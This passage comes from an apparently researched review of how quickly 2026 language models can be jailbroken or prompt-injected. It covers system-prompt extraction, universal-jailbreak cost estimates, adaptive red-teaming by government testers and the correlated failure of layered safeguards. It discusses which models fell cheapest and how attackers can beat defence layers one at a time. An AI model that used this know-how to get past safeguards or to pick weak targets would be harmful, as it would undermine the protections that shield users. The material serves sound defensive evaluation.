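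Han traced much of Hermes's advantage to a label. Hermes marks messages from other agents with a warning that the sender is untrusted, whereas OpenClaw's label gives only the route the message took, and Claude Code adds no label. When Han replaced Hermes's warning with neutral wording, successful attacks rose from none in 20 to 12 in 20. Han ran this test on the combination of model and attack where the front ends had differed most, so the typical effect is probably smaller. Labels also can't explain all the differences between front ends, because models refused more often in Claude Code, which has no label, than in OpenClaw, which has one.

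Refusal rates also don't determine how often attacks succeed. OpenClaw had the lowest refusal rate, yet attacks succeeded against it 24% of the time, compared with 45% for Claude Code, partly because OpenClaw blocked some actions after the model had agreed to them. An attacker could use results like these to pick the weakest target. But Han measured the effect of the text around an attack and didn't test whether knowing that text makes an attack easier.

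### How often attackers recover a system prompt

Attackers can easily extract the system prompts of custom GPTs. Ogundoyin and colleagues succeeded with about 92% of the apps they attacked. The same attack prompts extracted nothing from any of the eight OpenAI models, though a general chatbot has no outside developer's instructions to leak.

Zheng and colleagues report recovering system prompts from all 41 of the commercial models they tested in January 2026. The conversations averaged 4.8 turns for models with private weights and 2.4 for those with public ones. Recovering the prompt before starting a five-query jailbreak could therefore double the number of queries an attacker needs.

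Most of these results are weaker than the word "recovered" suggests. The researchers counted an attempt as a success if repeated tries produced similar text, which shows that the answers were consistent but not that they were correct. By their own grading, 68% of the recoveries were weak paraphrases containing little beyond the model's identity and general guidelines. Another 29% had detailed rules, and only one model (2%) gave the actual wording. The researchers reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to the models' developer interfaces, where the customer normally supplies the system prompt. Some of the 41 models may therefore have had no hidden prompt to find, and may have described their training instead.

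Their tests with known prompts are more informative. They gave four leading models a system prompt and scored how closely the recovered version matched its meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. The average was 0.72 with no defence. Telling the model not to reveal its instructions lowered this only to 0.68, and Claude Opus 4.5 leaked slightly more with the instruction than without it. A longer defence that described the known kinds of extraction attack lowered the average to 0.59. An instruction to keep the prompt secret is therefore weak protection, though the scores don't measure what share of the text was recovered.

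It is less clear what an attacker gains from the text of the system prompt. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) studied 407 leaked, reconstructed or published system prompts from 62 companies. By a rough automatic count, 58% of the words dealt with tools and procedures and about 5% with safety policy. Rules emphasised with words like "never" or "critical" were about eleven times as likely to concern tools as harmful content. A leaked prompt could therefore help someone misuse an agent's tools, but it contains relatively little about what the model will refuse.

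Zheng and colleagues argue that recovering a prompt is the first stage of a larger attack, since it can expose a model's safety exceptions and filter rules. This is reasonable, but they measured how well they could recover prompts, not whether a recovered prompt made a jailbreak easier. There is a little evidence on the other side. Anthropic publishes system prompts for its Claude models, including Fable 5, and Patsakis and colleagues found a leaked Fable 5 prompt more than six times as long as the published one. Testers who looked for a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in July 2026 still found none. Knowing the prompt evidently isn't enough to defeat a well-defended model, although it may save queries on a weaker one.

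### When the developer's instructions come first

Companies also train models to rank instructions by their source. The provider's rules come first, then the application developer's, then the user's, and text returned by tools comes last. If this works, a user can't cancel a developer's rule by telling the model to ignore it.

The newest models are close to perfect on this narrow task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 99.99% at resisting users who try to override higher-ranking instructions, and describes the test as saturated. The attacks came from OpenAI's own automated attacker, and the company trains its models against that kind of attacker, so outsiders may do better. There is a hint of this in the prompt injection results. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks in OpenAI's internal tests, but an estimated 8.5% of those in a set that Gray Swan collected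 succeeded within 15 attempts.

Even a perfect score wouldn't stop the attacks that RedAgent tends to use. A user who asks a scriptwriting app for a violent script isn't overriding the developer's instructions, because the developer told the model to write scripts. The ranking applies when instructions conflict, and a request that fits the application's purpose may not conflict with any. OpenAI therefore tests jailbreaks separately.

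The ranking also doesn't help when the attacker is the developer. Anyone who pays for developer access to a model can write the system prompt or leave it out. In their main benchmark, Xu and colleagues gave several of the models a sentence or two about being a helpful assistant and left Llama 2's prompt empty. The empty prompt probably helps explain why PAIR did so much better against Llama 2 in their tests than in those run by PAIR's designers, who kept the default safety prompt.

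Developers should therefore assume that users will read the system prompt, and keep passwords, private data and anything else sensitive out of it. Ogundoyin and colleagues recommend storing such data externally and fetching it through secure calls. Important rules also need enforcement outside the prompt. If a coding agent must never delete a database, the developer should withhold the permission to delete it. Safety wording is still worth including, since it reduced unsafe actions in every model that Gupta and colleagues tested. But an attacker who uses the developer interface directly bypasses that wording, so the provider's own safeguards have to work without it.

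## How quickly do the models of 2026 fall?

The speed depends on the model and on whether the attacker can adapt. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran 1,500 fixed attacks against four leading models. Hundreds of them worked as universal jailbreaks on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none did on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But experts at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, could change their attacks as they went. They found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of their tests on GPT-5.6, often within hours.

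### FAR.AI's test of four models

Timm and colleagues started from 67 known jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. There are more than 100 million valid ways to combine these, so the team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses) put together another 500 by hand. The toolkit never changed an attack in response to what the model did.

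The 360 harmful goals covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Trying every attack on every goal for all four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts, so the team worked in three stages. It first tried each attack on eight goals per domain. An attack that succeeded on at least four moved on to 24 other goals, and one that succeeded on half of those moved on to the full 72. It had to succeed on 54 of the 72, or 75%, to count as universal for that domain.

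Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the red-teamer's 500 combinations, 385 were universal in at least one domain on Grok and 231 on Gemini. On Grok, that is a success rate of 77%, compared with 6% for random combinations. Neither method found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, or for the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which the team had tested two weeks earlier.

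The expert did better by including techniques with a good record and leaving out those that don't help. The two methods' success rates were strongly correlated across models and domains (a rank correlation of 0.93), so the expert seems to have exploited the same weak points rather than found new ones. The expert wrote one set of attacks for all the models, so someone who concentrated on a single model could probably do better still.

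A newer model isn't always safer. The red-teamer's attacks included ten universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four domains they included at least as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3.

FAR.AI tested Fable 5 after Anthropic had added a classifier aimed at the jailbreak that led to the model's withdrawal. The classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of tests, according to an Anthropic figure relayed by F5, a company that sells security software. Anthropic restored access to the model on 1 July, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, and FAR.AI tested it about two weeks later.

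Repeating a harmful request without a jailbreak now rarely works on any of the four models. Timm and colleagues also tested this, asking each question ten times. Grok 4.5 gave at least one harmful answer for 15 of the 360 goals, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol for one each, and Fable 5 for none.

The same runs suggest that external safeguards helped stop the attacks. Fable 5's safeguards rejected all the plain requests before the model began to answer. Grok's and Gemini's rejected at least 80% of the biological requests but far fewer of the others, and biology was the only domain in which random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. External safeguards can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol's blocked few of the plain chemical requests before generation, and the runs still found no universal chemical jailbreak for it.

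### What the prices mean

FAR.AI reports an average cost of $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It calculated these averages by dividing what it spent on random search by the number of jailbreaks it found. They imply total spending of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

An attacker needs only one universal jailbreak, and ten versions of the same trick are not much more use than one. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost of finding the first. Their imagined attacker takes combinations in random order, tries each on 8 goals, and drops it unless it succeeds on at least half. The attacker tests each survivor on 103 goals in total, enough to be fairly sure that it is universal, and stops at the first to pass. The expected cost is

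cost = c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × (N / W) × R,

where c is the average price of an attempt, s is the average chance that a combination survives the first test, N is the number of combinations, W is the number expected to pass both tests, and R is a correction for near-duplicates that is never less than 1.

Suppose an attempt costs two cents, a tenth of the combinations pass the first test, 1 in 100 would pass both tests, and near-duplicates double the length of the search. The attacker then makes an average of 17.5 attempts on each of 200 combinations, which costs $70.

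With the real data, finding the first universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. Both ranges exclude biology. An attacker who skips the quick first test and runs the full test on every combination pays roughly five to eleven times as much.

The average price per jailbreak and the estimated price of a first jailbreak can give opposite impressions. FAR.AI's plain-language summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, says that Grok's price fell to $24 for cyberattacks, which makes cyber look like its weakest domain. But a first jailbreak is estimated to cost $206 in cyber, the most of Grok's four vulnerable domains. Perhaps many of the cyber jailbreaks were variations on a few ideas, which would lower the average without helping someone find the first. The summary also says, wrongly, that $58 bought an attack that worked in every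 domain. The test found no universal biological jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and the $58 average counts attacks that are universal within any single domain.

The formula gives an infinite cost for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol because W is zero. Timm and colleagues instead set W to 3, following a standard statistical rule. If 3 in every 1,000 combinations worked, a sample of 1,000 would still contain no working ones about 5% of the time. The resulting cost is $14,200, which they describe as the least an attacker would probably have to spend if a universal jailbreak exists.

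This figure is best read as "too expensive for this test to measure". It is the same for both models and in all five domains, and it doesn't change when the attacker skips the quick first test, although skipping it greatly raises the cost for Grok and Gemini. The figure also applies only to an attacker who searches at random among these combinations.

The search took many attempts even for the weakest model. The first stage alone used 40,000 attempts per model on random combinations, or about 635 for each universal jailbreak found for Grok and 2,200 for each one found for Gemini. Once found, a universal jailbreak works on a single attempt at least three times out of four.

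### What the graders may have missed

The automated graders missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If the misses were spread evenly across attacks, an attack would need a true success rate of about 98% to be recorded at the required 75%, so the counts for Grok and Gemini could be far too low.

The problem is worst in biology, where the graders missed a third of the real jailbreaks. These misses must have been spread unevenly across attacks, because the graders passed ten universal biological jailbreaks of Grok 4.3. If they had missed a third of every attack's successes, even an attack that always worked would have been recorded at 67%, too low to count as universal. Still, finding no biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence of safety than finding none in any domain for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

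Grading errors are unlikely to explain those zeros. The labellers read 100 randomly chosen responses each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after rechecking the disputed cases, found no real jailbreaks. These were older versions, but they came from the same developers and had similar results.

### Experts who can adapt

Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which react to the target as they search, because repeating them across thousands of combinations and hundreds of goals would take too many resources. They also write that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. By their own account, then, the leaderboard is least informative about its highest-ranked models.

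The UK AI Security Institute fills some of this gap by recording how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. For one category of misuse, the time rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. This result covers only one category, and the institute's tests of a single model in 2025 showed that some categories can be much less well defended than others. In 2026 its testers took about six hours to find a universal cyber jailbreak of GPT-5.5, one of the models for which FAR.AI found none.

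The results for GPT-5.6 were similar. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds of testing and fixes, and the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits, with no apparent loss of hacking skill. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak before launch, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

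The main reason the institute succeeded where FAR.AI didn't is probably that its testers could learn from each failure. OpenAI also showed them information that no customer gets: the exact wording of its safety policy, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in. This is often called grey-box access, because it lies between black-box access and full access to the model. An outsider would presumably need longer, but nobody has measured how much longer.

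The tests also used different tasks. FAR.AI sent chat messages and graded the replies, while the institute's testers also looked at long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, where models tend to refuse less. The versions differed too, since FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week after its launch, when OpenAI had already worked on the jailbreaks from the institute's rounds. So the two results don't contradict each other, because a model can resist every attack on a fixed list and still be jailbroken by a skilled person who can try other attacks.

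Cisco, a networking and security company, compared single-message attacks with multi-turn attacks on 15 proprietary models. Single messages succeeded 2.2% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.7% on GPT-5.4. Over several turns of conversation, the rates rose to 11.2% and 24.7%. On Gemini 3 Pro, and on Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off, they rose by more than 54 percentage points. But multi-turn attacks worked less well than single messages on all three of Amazon's Nova models. Turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks by 45 percentage points. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 at its highest reasoning level, so a low reasoning setting doesn't explain the model's poor result.

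### Hours, dollars and queries

Converting these results to dollars does not make them directly comparable. At $200 an hour, six hours of an expert's time costs $1,200, far less than the $14,200 that FAR.AI gives as a minimum for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the $1,200 leaves out the years it took to become an expert, and FAR.AI's figure leaves out the cost of building the toolkit.

OpenAI's search shows that computing power can be a poor substitute for skill. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours (each an hour on one A100, a common AI chip) searching automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. Even at a dollar an hour, that would cost more than $700,000. With the best attack OpenAI found, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks on a hacking benchmark when blocking was turned off, almost exactly its score without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, it solved 10.0% at first and none after OpenAI's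 fixes. Meanwhile, the institute's experts found working jailbreaks in hours.

Each query gives the developer another chance to notice the attack. FAR.AI's random search of Grok cost less than $4,000 but sent at least 40,000 attempts, nearly all of which failed. A person working for six hours sends far fewer. Hours best indicate how many people could mount an attack, dollars whether they could automate it, and queries whether the developer could catch them. The five-query claim is about detection, but the published results of the institute's tests on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 don't give a query count.

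### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and described it as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's main evidence comes from running a fixed set of adversarial prompts against the models without the filters used in deployment. The table shows the share of attacks each model resisted, and also covers GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models in the GPT-6 family.

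| Type of attack | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cyber | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

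The jump is real but exaggerated. OpenAI built the set from prompts that its attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, which makes Astra's scores more convincing, but they still measure its performance against attacks written for its predecessors.

On its own, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted only 6% of the high-risk biological attacks in OpenAI's set, but FAR.AI found no universal biological jailbreak for the deployed product. The two tests used different attacks, and OpenAI had chosen its set to be hard. Even so, a gap this large suggests that much of the deployed product's resistance comes from the safeguards around the model.

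Astra's weakest score is in cyber, where 8.5% of attacks succeeded. Five independent attempts of the same quality would give an attacker a 36% chance of achieving each goal. The true figure for repeated attacks that don't adapt should be lower, and in practice the attacker would also have to get past the filters.

OpenAI ran a second test with attackers that adapt over several turns. It reports the result as a worst-case curve, where the model counts as successful over n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A model that resisted 99% of independent attempts would score about 90% over ten attempts and 37% over a hundred. Astra did better on this test than earlier models, against attackers quite different from those it had trained with.

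The curve also becomes less reliable as n grows, since a single grading mistake can turn a success into a failure. OpenAI made this point when it ran a similar test on GPT-5.6, and called the results directional rather than definitive. It found that Sol was about as robust as GPT-5.5.

Outside testers did worse against Astra than they had against GPT-5.6. Four private red-teaming organisations attacked the full system, again with grey-box access that showed them which stage had blocked each attempt. None found a qualifying jailbreak, meaning one that unlocked behaviour OpenAI's policies forbid while leaving the model able to do the work well. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and then added defences against them.

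This is good evidence of progress, but it isn't a repeat of the tests that GPT-5.6 failed. The system card's account of jailbreak testing doesn't include a round by the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI also sets a high bar for what counts as a jailbreak, so the four organisations may still have got some harmful answers.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran a simpler check by sending the protected system a set of requests that it thought a model should refuse. Astra refused 82.9%, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%, so some of the added safety came from refusing more in general.

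### Prompt injection

System cards usually report prompt injection next to jailbreaks, and the two are easy to confuse. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get something that the model should refuse to give anyone. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by hiding instructions in a web page or an email, hoping that an AI agent working for the user will follow them. The instruction may be harmless in itself, such as forwarding a message, so the model has to recognise that it came from someone with no authority to give it. The attacker may also never see how the agent responded, which makes it harder to adapt the attack.

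A low score on one attack therefore doesn't guarantee a low score on the other, but prompt injection has become harder too. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that prompt injection success rates had been declining. On Gray Swan's set of 1,810 attacks from public contests earlier in 2026, the estimated success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

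OpenAI's internal test shows a much bigger improvement. The failure rate per attempt fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about eighteenfold, while the rate on Gray Swan's attacks fell about threefold. The two tests use different counting methods, which accounts for some of the gap. The rest is probably because OpenAI used the same automated attacker, GPT-Red, in both training and testing. Gray Swan's set is more independent, but it consists of old attacks, and an attacker who adapts to Astra might achieve a success rate above 8.5%.

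OpenAI also tested "dots", agents that run on Astra and handle a user's email and other accounts around the clock. GPT-Red sent them 16,600 malicious emails mixed with ordinary ones, and none worked. In a second test, it refined its emails using the agent's previous responses. It made 2,638 attempts across 100 separate chains, and none worked. Zero successes in 100 chains is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3% per chain.

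### Models with public weights

The number of queries needed for a jailbreak is a poor measure of security for models whose weights anyone can download. An attacker can run such a model privately, without filters or monitoring, and can directly alter how it produces text.

In FAR.AI's study, Timm and colleagues needed a model that would write harmful requests and answer them, so that they could build marking schemes showing their graders what a harmful answer looks like. They used a jailbroken version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese model with public weights. It wrote most of the requests and answered each of the 360 ten times. The researchers discarded the answers that didn't comply and built the marking schemes from the rest. This isn't a measured success rate, and the researchers checked the answers for compliance rather than accuracy. But it means that a safety team could routinely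 use a capable open model to produce material that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol almost never produced.

### Where a handful of queries is still enough

The table sets the main results side by side. The last row concerns prompt injection and the others concern jailbreaks.

| Model | Tester | Attacker | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | FAR.AI | Random fixed attacks | $58 per universal jailbreak | 63 of 1,000 universal |
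| Grok 4.5 | FAR.AI | Fixed attacks chosen by an expert | 500 combinations | 385 universal |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | FAR.AI | Random fixed attacks | $278 per universal jailbreak | 18 of 1,000 universal |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | FAR.AI | Fixed attacks chosen by an expert | 500 combinations | 231 universal |
| Claude Fable 5 | FAR.AI | Both kinds of fixed attack | Over $14,000 (estimate for random search) | None universal |
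| GPT-5.6 Sol | FAR.AI | Both kinds of fixed attack | Over $14,000 (estimate for random search) | None universal |
| GPT-5.5 | UK AI Security Institute | Adaptive experts | About six hours | Universal cyber jailbreak |
| GPT-5.6 | UK AI Security Institute | Adaptive experts with grey-box access | Often within hours | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round |
| GPT-6 Astra, without filters | OpenAI | Fixed attacks aimed at older models | One attempt | 1.7% to 8.5% succeeded, by category |
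| GPT-6 Astra | Four private organisations | Expert and automated attacks with grey-box access | Pre-release testing | None that met the severity criteria |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | Prompt injection | 15 attempts | 8.5% succeeded |

In July 2026, a handful of queries was still enough to jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro if the attacker started with good material. Someone who picked five of the red-teamer's 500 combinations at random would have had a more than 99% chance on Grok, and about a 95% chance on Gemini, of getting at least one that was universal in some domain. With five random combinations instead of the red-teamer's, the chances would have been 28% and 9%. RedAgent's result also depended on good material, since it started with a library of other people's jailbreaks.

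The claim that black-box models can be jailbroken in a handful of queries no longer fits Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Astra for weapons and cyberattacks, where developers have worked hardest on their defences. Even experts with inside help sometimes needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6. Once found, though, such a jailbreak would take only one query per request until the developer blocked it. FAR.AI didn't test less serious kinds of harm, and few-query attacks may well still work for those.

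The results also go out of date quickly. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7 both came out after FAR.AI's July test. Grok 4.7 ranks third in F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, just ahead of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. F5 uses its own scoring method, so this doesn't show that Grok 4.7 would pass FAR.AI's test, but it is a reason not to assume that Grok is still as easy to jailbreak as it was in July.

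## If each layer can be beaten quickly, why should several do better?

The usual case for layered safeguards runs as follows:

1. An attacker can beat any single layer in a few tries.
2. Beating all the layers at once is much harder.
3. So a developer should use several layers.

RedAgent's results support the claim that single layers fall quickly, at least for the models of 2024, but they give no reason to think that several layers will do much better. If one trick beats a model's refusal training in five tries, the same trick may also beat the filters on either side of it, and then three layers protect no better than one. How much the extra layers help depends on how often they all fail together, which can't be measured by testing each layer by itself.

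Many people in the field accept the argument in some form. McKenzie and colleagues point out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all cite defence in depth in their safety plans. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues more generally that no single technique guarantees enough safety, so a very high level of safety usually requires several. Timm and colleagues think an AI system should have backup safeguards, just as a plane should be able to land safely after one engine fails.

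The comparison with engines is weaker than it looks. A worn part in one engine doesn't usually cause the other to wear out at the same time. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a paper from a NASA-led project, notes that this independence can make duplicated hardware much more reliable, but that duplicating software doesn't automatically do the same, because software failures come from design faults. Two copies of a program with the same bug fail on the same input. Safeguards also face an attacker who is looking for a way to defeat all of them at once.

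Timm and colleagues also have some evidence from experience. The most robust systems they tested, from Anthropic and OpenAI, appear to result from more than a year's work on layered safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol fits this pattern, since much of its resistance seems to come from the safeguards around the model. But a year's work can also improve each layer, so this evidence doesn't separate the benefit of several layers from that of one very good one.

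### Three layers that each stop four attempts in five

Suppose a system has three layers, and each lets through one harmful attempt in five. If every try succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p tries on average, so beating any one layer alone would take an average of five. The number needed to beat all three depends on how often they all fail on the same attempt.

If the layers fail independently and one input has to pass all of them, the chance of success is 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5, or 1 in 125. The attacker needs 125 tries on average.

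Now suppose the attacker can tell which layer blocked each attempt, solve the layers one at a time, and keep each solution. Each layer takes five tries, so three layers take 15, or 13 if the try that solves one layer also counts as the first try at the next. The tries add up instead of multiplying, so six layers would take only 30, compared with 15,625 in the independent case.

If exactly the same inputs beat every layer, the attacker needs five tries, and two of the three layers add nothing.

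Real systems probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose one attempt in ten exploits a weakness that all three layers share and so beats all of them, while each layer's overall rate is still one in five. Each layer must then let through a fraction q of the other attempts, where

0.1 + 0.9q = 0.2,

which gives q = 1/9. If the layers fail independently on those other attempts, the chance of beating all three is

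0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101,

and the attacker needs about 10 tries instead of 125. Nearly 99% of the successes come from the shared weakness.

More generally, if n layers each let through a fraction p of attempts, and a fraction s beats all of them through a shared weakness, the chance of success is

s + (1 − s) × [(p − s)/(1 − s)]^n.

This probability never falls below s, however many layers are added. With s at one in ten, two layers take 9 tries, three take 9.9, and a hundred would still take only 10. Even a shared weakness that works in only one attempt in a hundred cuts the figure for three layers to 59 tries, less than half what it would be if the layers were independent.

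| Safeguards | Average tries | Chance of success within 5 tries | Within 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 5 | 67% | Over 99.9% |
| Three layers that fail independently | 125 | 4% | 33% |
| Three layers, solved one at a time | 15 | 6% | 99.9% |
| Three layers, with one attempt in ten beating all | 10 | 41% | 99.5% |
| Three layers that the same inputs beat | 5 | 67% | Over 99.9% |

In every row of the table, testing each layer separately would show that it lets through one attempt in five. A developer therefore can't tell from these results whether the system will last for 125 tries or for five.

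The table also shows that the advantage of solving the layers one at a time depends on how many queries the attacker can make. With five, this approach is hardly more successful than trying to beat independent layers all at once. With fifty, it almost always succeeds, while an attacker who has to beat independent layers all at once still fails two times out of three. Noticing the failed attempts and closing the account therefore matters a good deal.

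These figures come from a simple model in which every try is independent and has the same chance of success. Real attackers learn from their failures, so 125 is probably too high for them. The figure of 15 may be too low because it assumes that the separate solutions work together. A request disguised well enough to pass a filter may also confuse the model answering it.

The model also covers only the effort needed to find an attack. Layers can make a universal jailbreak much harder to find without making it any harder to use.

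### Programs that failed together

Engineers argued about the same assumption long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams separately write programs for the same job, and a computer runs them all and takes a majority vote. Its proponents hope that different programmers will make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for an anti-missile system that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million randomly generated inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested 28th version.

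Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Some of the students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and every input that made the second program fail also made the first fail. Drawing students from two universities didn't prevent this, since the shared faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both.

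Knight and Leveson concluded that independence did not hold for the problem they had chosen, and that a multi-version system may be less reliable than the theory predicts. They did not conclude that the method never works. They also noted that hardware can have the same problem, citing an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

The extra versions still helped a lot. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that a single program failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, and a group of three on about 40, roughly a 17-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the groups of three would have failed on about one input per million, an improvement of more than 600-fold.

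A stack of safeguards has one advantage over these groups of programs, because a harmful answer gets through only if every layer fails, whereas two failures out of three are enough to defeat a majority vote.

The reply mainly addressed Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students, who argued that a more disciplined way of writing the programs would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered that a NASA-led group had since tested 20 programs written by a method close to the one their critics favoured, and had also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

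Knight and Leveson's second point matters more for safeguards. Their critics had counted identical faults, which two programs rarely shared. But Knight and Leveson found that programs often failed on the same input because of faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the code. Two safeguards with different designs could likewise miss the same jailbreak for different reasons. A developer has to test both on the same attacks to find out whether they do.

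Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. To be 95% confident that a stack lets through fewer than one attempt in a million, a tester would need about three million representative attempts with no successes, compared with about 375 for a rate below one in 125.

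Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) attributes renewed interest in the question to language models, which have made it easy to write several versions of a program. The answer so far is much the same as before. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study in which Nogueira and colleagues had twelve AI models write programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A majority vote among five of them achieved less than half of the reliability gain expected from independent failures.

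*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites evidence that models make more similar errors as they become more capable. If that applies to safeguards, buying the input filter from one leading company and the output filter from another may provide less protection over time.

### Why separate layers fail on the same attacks

Programs written independently can still fail on the same inputs, partly because some inputs are harder than others. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied this idea to intrusion detectors, which watch computer systems for signs of an attack.

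Let θ_A(x) be the probability that detector A misses a particular attack x, and let Q_A be the average of this probability over all attacks. Define θ_B(x) and Q_B in the same way for detector B. Even if the two detectors fail independently on each particular attack,

P(both miss the next attack) = Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The last term is the covariance, which is positive if A and B tend to miss the same attacks.

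For example, suppose that half of all attacks are obvious, that all three layers catch every obvious attack, and that each layer misses 40% of the rest. Each layer still lets through one attack in five. But the three together let through 0.5 × 0.4³, or 3.2%, so the attacker needs about 31 tries rather than the 125 needed if the layers failed independently. An attacker who learns to avoid the obvious attacks needs about 16. The layers fail together only because the same attacks are hard for all of them, since in this example they share no fault and exchange no information.

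Littlewood and Strigini say that claims of independent failure are "rarely (if ever) correct". In some of the software experiments they reviewed, the covariance was far larger than Q_A × Q_B, so a calculation that left out the covariance would have missed most of the risk.

They also describe a group of servers that an attacker wants to break into. If each server has its own strong password, the attacker has to guess every one, so the effort grows in proportion to the number of servers. But if all the servers run software with the same hidden flaw, extra servers add almost no work for an attacker who exploits it. How much protection the extra servers provide therefore depends on the attack.

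Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the relationship for language-model safeguards in terms of a correlation, ρ. If two layers let through fractions p₁ and p₂ of the same set of inputs, the fraction that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

If two layers each let through one attempt in five, an attempt gets past both with probability 0.04 + 0.16ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their failures. A correlation of 0.25 doubles the attacker's chance of success, from 4% with uncorrelated failures to 8%.

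Positive correlation reduces the benefit of a second layer but, as Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, doesn't remove it. The second layer helps whenever it blocks anything that gets past the first. If the layers don't interfere with each other, a stack is never easier to beat than its strongest layer. This is a much weaker claim than saying the layers' strengths multiply, but it doesn't require the layers to be independent.

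Alotaibi and Ahmed, whose own tests used small, old open models, also warn against measuring ρ by attacking each safeguard separately and comparing which harmful goals succeeded. An adaptive attacker writes a different prompt for each safeguard, so two safeguards could fail on all the same goals without any one prompt getting past both. The formula needs results from testing the same prompts against every safeguard.

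### Weak defences against a fully informed attacker

The formulas assume a fixed mixture of attacks, but attackers choose the mixture. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) studied the worst case, in which the attacker knows the model, its weights and every defence. The work used image classifiers, which an attacker can fool with tiny changes to a picture.

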